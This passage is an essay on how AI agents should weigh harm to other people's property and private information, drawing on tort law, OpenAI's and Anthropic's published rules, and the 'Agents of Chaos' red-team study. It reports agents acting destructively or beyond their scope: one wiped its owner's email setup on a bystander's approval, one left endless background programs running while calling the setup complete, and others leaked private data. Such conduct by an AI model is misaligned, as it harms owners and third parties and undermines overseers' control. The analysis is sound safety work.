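- Who could restore the earlier state, how soon, and with how much effort?
- Would an equivalent serve the owner as well?
- What does the owner lose in the meantime?
- What does the agent know about these answers, and what could it check?

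No court uses this list. It combines the factors in § 222A with ideas from the law of injunctions and from the choice between property rules and liability rules, which courts apply to different disputes. Some answers on the list stop the agent outright, whereas a court deciding under § 222A whether someone converted a chattel weighs all the factors together.

Desai and Riedl (2026) take a similar approach to agency law in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They use the rules for human agents to specify which harms an AI agent should avoid and which goals it should meet, then look for ways to meet that specification in software. They do this because they doubt that rules written for people will work if designers impose them directly on programs.

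Some answers should forbid an act until the agent has permission, and others should only count against it. A reasonable way to divide them is to ask whether the agent can judge the loss, as it can with ordinary printer paper. If only the owner knows what a thing is worth, or the owner has already refused, the agent has nothing reliable to compare with the benefit of its task. On that test, the agent should stop and get permission if any of these is true:

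- The owner has refused, or has put up a barrier such as a password.
- Nobody could restore the thing and no equivalent would serve, or the agent hasn't checked.
- The owner may need the thing before they could have it back.
- The agent would keep the thing, or treat it as its user's own.
- The act would reveal information that someone has reason to keep private.

The permission has to come from the person who would bear the loss, who often isn't the user. That person can give it in advance and in general terms. For example, editing rights to a shared spreadsheet include permission to correct a figure, though probably not to reorganise the spreadsheet. The main exception to needing permission is an emergency that would meet the conditions for necessity.

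The remaining answers add to the cost of an option. In rough form,

cost = e + u × t + q × v

Here e is the effort of restoring the thing, no matter who does it. The owner is without the thing for t hours and loses u for each hour. The restoration fails with probability q, in which case the owner loses v.

Suppose an agent edits a configuration file that many programs use, so that its own tests pass. The edit stops 20 programmers from working for an hour, until one of them spends five minutes restoring the old version. If each programmer's time is worth $60 an hour, the cost of reversing the edit (e) is $5 and the cost of the lost work (u × t) is $1,200. An agent that considered only how hard the edit was to reverse would count the $5 and leave out the $1,200.

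The formula is useful when q is close to zero or the agent knows v. Otherwise, v is a guess about what something means to somebody else, and the agent should ask that person.

### Eight actions in order

The table applies these questions to eight things that an agent might do, running roughly from the least serious to the most.

| Action | Verb | What mostly decides it | What the agent should do |
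| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting a temporary file that it made itself | Destroying | Nobody else uses the file, and a program can rebuild it | Go ahead |
| Spending the user's money | Using up | Whether the price is within a limit the user set | Go ahead within the limit and count the price; ask above it |
| Borrowing another team's idle computing time | Using | Whether the team allows it, and whether the job stops when they want the machine | Ask once for general permission, and set a time to stop |
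| Editing a shared configuration | Altering | Who else depends on it, and how long their work would stop | Make small edits that the task calls for, and tell people; ask about anything wider |
| Overwriting a colleague's draft | Altering or destroying | Whether the old version survives where the colleague can find it | Save a separate copy, or ask |
| Deleting a backup | Destroying | Whether the original is sound and another independent copy exists | Check both, then ask |
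| Using a credential found by chance | Using | Nobody gave the agent this access | Leave it alone, report it and ask |
| Publishing a private document | None of the four | Nobody can make readers forget it | Hold it back until the person it concerns agrees |

Two of the actions that destroy something are five rows apart in the ranking. One use that looks harmless is also five rows away from spending money, which people tend to worry about more. Money is easy to replace, and the user can settle most of the question in advance by setting a limit. But the user can't always cancel the loss from a bad transaction. Desai and Riedl mention the head of a company who used AI to handle customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them, and the business bore the loss.

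Deleting a backup harms nobody immediately. Suppose the originals are worth $5,000 to their owner and have a 2% chance of failing before anyone makes another copy. The backup is then worth about $100. An agent could weigh that against the price of storage if it knew the originals were intact. If it hasn't opened them, it may be about to delete the only good copy, so it has to check them before it even asks whether to delete the backup.

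Where the table has the agent tell people what it did, it matters whom it tells. Desai and Riedl want AI agents to explain themselves so that users can see when and how to reverse what the agents have done. If the agent has changed somebody else's configuration, the explanation should go to the people whose programs read that configuration, since the user may never notice that anything broke.

### A key in somebody's code

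Using a credential, such as a password or an access key, is hard to rank because it doesn't change the credential. If an agent finds a key in a file and uses it, the file stays the same, and the owner still has the key, which works as well as before. An agent that ranked actions by their verb, or by their effect on the thing it handled, would rank this as about the most innocent action in the table.

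A key is important because of what it opens. Someone who finds a house key on the pavement and lets themselves in has trespassed in the house, even though they did the key no harm. The deletion of PocketOS's database also began with a found key.

The agent has some reason to use the key. The user owns the code and asked the agent to work on it, so the key may well open the user's own account. An employee who found it might think the company had left it there for whoever needed it. If the user has asked the agent to publish a website and the key is in a file of publishing settings, the key is there for that job, and the agent doesn't need to ask again.

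If an agent finds an access key while doing something else, it can infer only that somebody stored the key there. That person may have made it for a different program and may not remember how much it can do. The agent often can't find out without trying it. The user has also decided what the agent can reach by giving it some keys and withholding others. An agent that uses a key it wasn't given bypasses that decision, even if nobody thought of it as a refusal. Reading even one record with the key could count as unauthorised access to a computer, which is a federal crime in the United States in some circumstances.

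Desai and Riedl argue that technical limits can control software more firmly than the law controls a human agent, because programs usually reach one another through interfaces that accept only certain requests. Their argument fits less well when an agent has found a key, because the interface checks whether the key is valid but normally can't tell whether the program presenting it has permission to use it. The interface then limits the agent only if whoever made the key gave it narrow powers.

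The agent should therefore leave the key alone, do whatever part of the job it can without it, and tell the user where the key is. Telling the user also helps them fix a security risk, since keys shouldn't be stored in code. If the user wants the agent to have access, they can issue a read-only key or one that expires in an hour.

### A private document on a public page

Suppose a small charity asks an agent to put the papers from its last board meeting on its website. One of them has an appendix that gives the diagnosis behind an employee's sick leave. The agent uploads everything. No file is lost or altered. The charity owns the document and asked for the upload, so a check for the owner's consent would pass.

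The harm is to the employee, who owns none of the papers. When an agent considers permission, it therefore has to ask whom the information concerns rather than who owns the document. In most American states, a person can sue someone who publicises private facts about them if a reasonable person would find the publicity highly offensive and the public has no legitimate concern with the facts. Publicity normally means reaching the public or a large group, so an email to one wrong address often wouldn't count. An agent should be stricter, because disclosure to even one person, such as a future employer, may harm the employee.

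The agent can restore the earlier state only for a short time. If it notices the mistake after two minutes, removes the page and sees in the server's log that nobody opened it, the employee has lost almost nothing. After a week, the agent can still prevent further harm by removing the page and asking search engines to drop their copies. But the loss grows with each reader, and neither these steps nor a payment to the employee changes what those readers know.

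Before the upload, the agent could have read the appendix in a few seconds. It could then have published the other papers, held this one back, and asked the charity whether the employee had agreed. It doesn't have to track down the employee itself, and can normally accept a plausible answer from the charity. If the charity doesn't answer, leaving the appendix unpublished does little harm.

The ranking is less helpful when the public would benefit from publication. If the appendix showed that the charity had hidden an outbreak of disease at its shelter, the people who sleep there would have a strong interest in knowing, and American privacy law might well not protect that information. The employee's name could still be removed, but somebody would have to judge what else the public needs to know, and asking what can be restored or replaced doesn't help with that judgment.

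### Two weeks of recorded mistakes

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers tried to get six agents to misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a chat service, their own storage and the power to run any command on their machines. Some ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the others on Kimi K2.5. The researchers wanted to show that certain failures can happen and did not try to measure how often, but we can still use their cases to test a ranking.

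A researcher named Natalie sent an agent called Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret from its owner, Chris. Later Natalie asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting one message, and eventually suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called the nuclear option. Natalie agreed, and agreed again when Ash checked with her, so Ash wiped its email setup. Chris had to reinstall it by hand, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

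Ash asked for confirmation and got it from someone who had nothing to lose. The email setup belonged to Chris. It had taken a long time to build, and only Chris could restore it. A system that required only a "yes" before a destructive command would have allowed this. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have suggested Natalie change the password.

Some other cases concern use, which the simple order puts at the bottom. A researcher told Ash and another agent to reply to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text in which AI companies measure and charge for use). At $5 per million tokens, that comes to 30 cents. Duration matters in the law of conversion mostly because owners usually lose more as time passes, but here nine days of unwanted use cost almost nothing. In a different test, a researcher sent about ten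 emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each, and that modest amount of storage was enough to stop the owner's email server from working.

Nobody had set an end to the more worrying use, so t in the formula had no limit. When a researcher asked Ash to keep watching a file for changes, Ash started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop later, but it left the existing programs running.

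Several agents also gave away private information. One refused to hand over a Social Security number from its owner's email, but when the same person asked for the whole message, it supplied the number along with bank and medical details. (The researchers had invented the owner and planted the data.) Another gave a stranger who claimed to be in a hurry a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the stranger. The first agent seems to have reacted to the wording of the request. If it had considered what the message would reveal, and to whom, it would have treated both requests alike.

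Ash later published a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained, and Ash offered to remove the name. By then, nobody could do much more. Alex kept rejecting Ash's offers and demanding more. Ash deleted names and notes from its memory files, agreed to leave the chat server, and stopped answering other people, until Chris said it could stay.

Alex had a real complaint, but the memory files and the agent's services belonged to Chris, and suffering a wrong doesn't entitle a person to somebody else's property. An agent trying to put something right should ask the same questions about the remedy as about any other action.

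### What developers write

AI companies have begun to publish rules on these matters. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has contained rules for agents since September 2025, and its October 2025 edition separates permission from harm in much the way suggested here. The assistant and the user first agree on what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The assistant may not go outside this scope, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. Within the scope, it should keep side effects small, "especially irreversible ones".

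OpenAI also prefers actions that the assistant can easily reverse to ones that the user would have to reverse. This preference accounts for some of the effort that the reachability measures left out. Before an irreversible step, the assistant should consider making a backup, trying a dry run and writing down how to undo the damage. Every scope must include a time after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. A working timer would have ended Ash's background programs.

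In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI says a good assistant offers to show the list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The user owns the emails and asked to have them deleted, so permission isn't really in doubt. Irreversibility still counts against deleting them, because the assistant may misjudge which emails the user meant.

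OpenAI's list of side effects includes sending private data to a website, which an agent can do just by opening a link. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about a tax credit, and a web page suggests checking eligibility at an address that contains the user's Social Security number. Opening that address would send the number to whoever runs the site. The list also includes expanding an agent's permissions, and another rule forbids the assistant from accumulating credentials for its own ends.

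OpenAI's rules differ most from this ranking in whose permission counts. Under them, only the original user or developer can approve a wider scope. The assistant should avoid disrupting other people, and other parts of the document restrict help with breaking the law. But neither the rule on scope nor the rule on side effects requires the assistant to get the owner's permission when a third party owns the property. Under those two rules, a user could approve a scope that included borrowing a neighbour's ladder without the neighbour's agreement.

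The rule on side effects is also less strict than it looks, because the benefits of a task can outweigh it. OpenAI gives the rule the highest level of authority, so users and developers can't switch it off, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "decision rubric", to balance against finishing the task quickly and effectively. OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries of those updates in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the rules on side effects.

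Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment. It lists factors that affect how much weight Claude should give a possible harm, including how likely and reversible it is, how many people it affects, whether Claude would cause it directly and whether anyone consented. This resembles § 222A, in which no factor has priority. Consent is one consideration among several, so a large enough benefit could in principle outweigh an owner's refusal.

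Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what someone asked it to do. Anthropic gives the example of a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than for doing so on the client's instructions. The higher standard would apply to nearly all side effects, since they are rarely requested.

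Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to take actions that "could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world", even if asked. It is more sensible to read irreversibility as part of what makes a harm severe, as the document does elsewhere, because a literal reading of "or" would rule out even deleting an old shopping list. The absolute prohibitions cover such things as weapons of mass destruction and attacks on power grids, and leave ordinary property to Claude's judgment.

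It is harder to learn how well models follow such rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents 596 test conversations that cover the whole *Model Spec* as it applies to text. An AI grader scored each response from 1 to 7 and counted a 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's newest models, complied in 87% of the conversations. But the set leaves out agents that take actions, which OpenAI measures internally with other tests, so the 87% is not evidence of how often the model would delete something it shouldn't.

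Ash's case suggests that an evaluator could extend such tests by running the same destructive task twice, with approval from the owner in one run and from a bystander in the other. An agent that went ahead both times would have learned to collect approval without learning that it has to come from the owner.

### Whether agents would ask too often

One objection is that an agent this careful would be useless. People delegate work so that they don't have to make every decision, and an agent that stopped to ask about each file would save them no time. Anthropic considers it a fault when Claude checks in needlessly on simple tasks, and warns Claude never to treat being unhelpful as automatically safe.

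Too many questions can also make an agent more dangerous. OpenAI warns that confirming trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Suppose an agent makes 60 changes in a day, and one is a serious mistake. If it asks about all 60, the user stops reading carefully and catches the mistake only 20% of the time. If it asks only about the five it ranks as most serious, the user reads each one properly and catches the mistake 90% of the time when it is among them. If the five include the mistake 80% of the time, the user catches it 72% of the time overall. With these figures, the shorter list is better as long as it includes the mistake more than about 22% of the time.

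So the objection is a good argument against asking about everything, and it makes the quality of the ranking more important, because the ranking determines which five questions the user sees. An agent that asks often may still fail to ask when it matters. Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how readily agents such as Ash went back to their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to work independently. Yet Ash wiped Chris's email without consulting Chris.

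Agents can also ask fewer questions without taking more risks. They can settle a budget and a list of permitted folders at the start, save up questions that aren't urgent, and continue the rest of the job while they wait for answers. They can often choose a version of an action that needs no permission, such as saving a colleague's draft under a new name.

An agent tidying a drive used by 400 people can't wait for 400 replies. Whoever manages the drive can usually decide for everyone, announce a date and give people time to object, as a human administrator would. This still causes some delay. If nobody has the authority to decide for everyone, the job probably shouldn't go ahead in that form, and a person would face the same problem.

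### People who own little

Another objection is that rules based on property protect those who own the most. An agent would have to ask about far more things belonging to a family with three houses than to someone who sleeps in a shelter and may own only a rucksack. The English court that turned homeless families away from empty council houses was protecting property nobody was using. An agent that follows such law would respect a rich company's refusal to lend an idle machine, even to a charity that badly needed it.

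The objection is strongest against a ranking based on prices, but the questions here concern what the owner loses. Suppose an agent has to block in either a $50 bicycle or a $50,000 car for a day. The bicycle is its owner's only way to reach a job that pays $100 a day, and the car is a spare its owner rarely drives. The agent should block in the car. Whether a thing is replaceable also depends partly on who owns it. A person with savings can replace a broken $400 phone the same afternoon and claim the money later, while someone without savings may have no phone for a month.

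An agent can also go wrong by asking only who owns a thing. Suppose a landlord's agent turns off the heating in a flat to save money. The landlord owns the boiler and has agreed, but the tenant will be cold. Tort law partly recognises such interests, since § 218 protects whoever possesses a chattel, even if someone else owns it. A designer should go further and have the agent ask who relies on a thing as well as who owns it, just as it has to ask whom a private document concerns.

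These changes would make an agent treat people's possessions more fairly, but would not redistribute them. Someone who thinks wealth is badly distributed will find that a serious limitation. The alternative would be to let agents decide whose refusals to override, but then thousands of copies of one model might make the same decision at once, without anyone having voted for it. If a legislature required the owners of idle machines to share them with charities, an agent could use the machines on those terms without the owners' consent.
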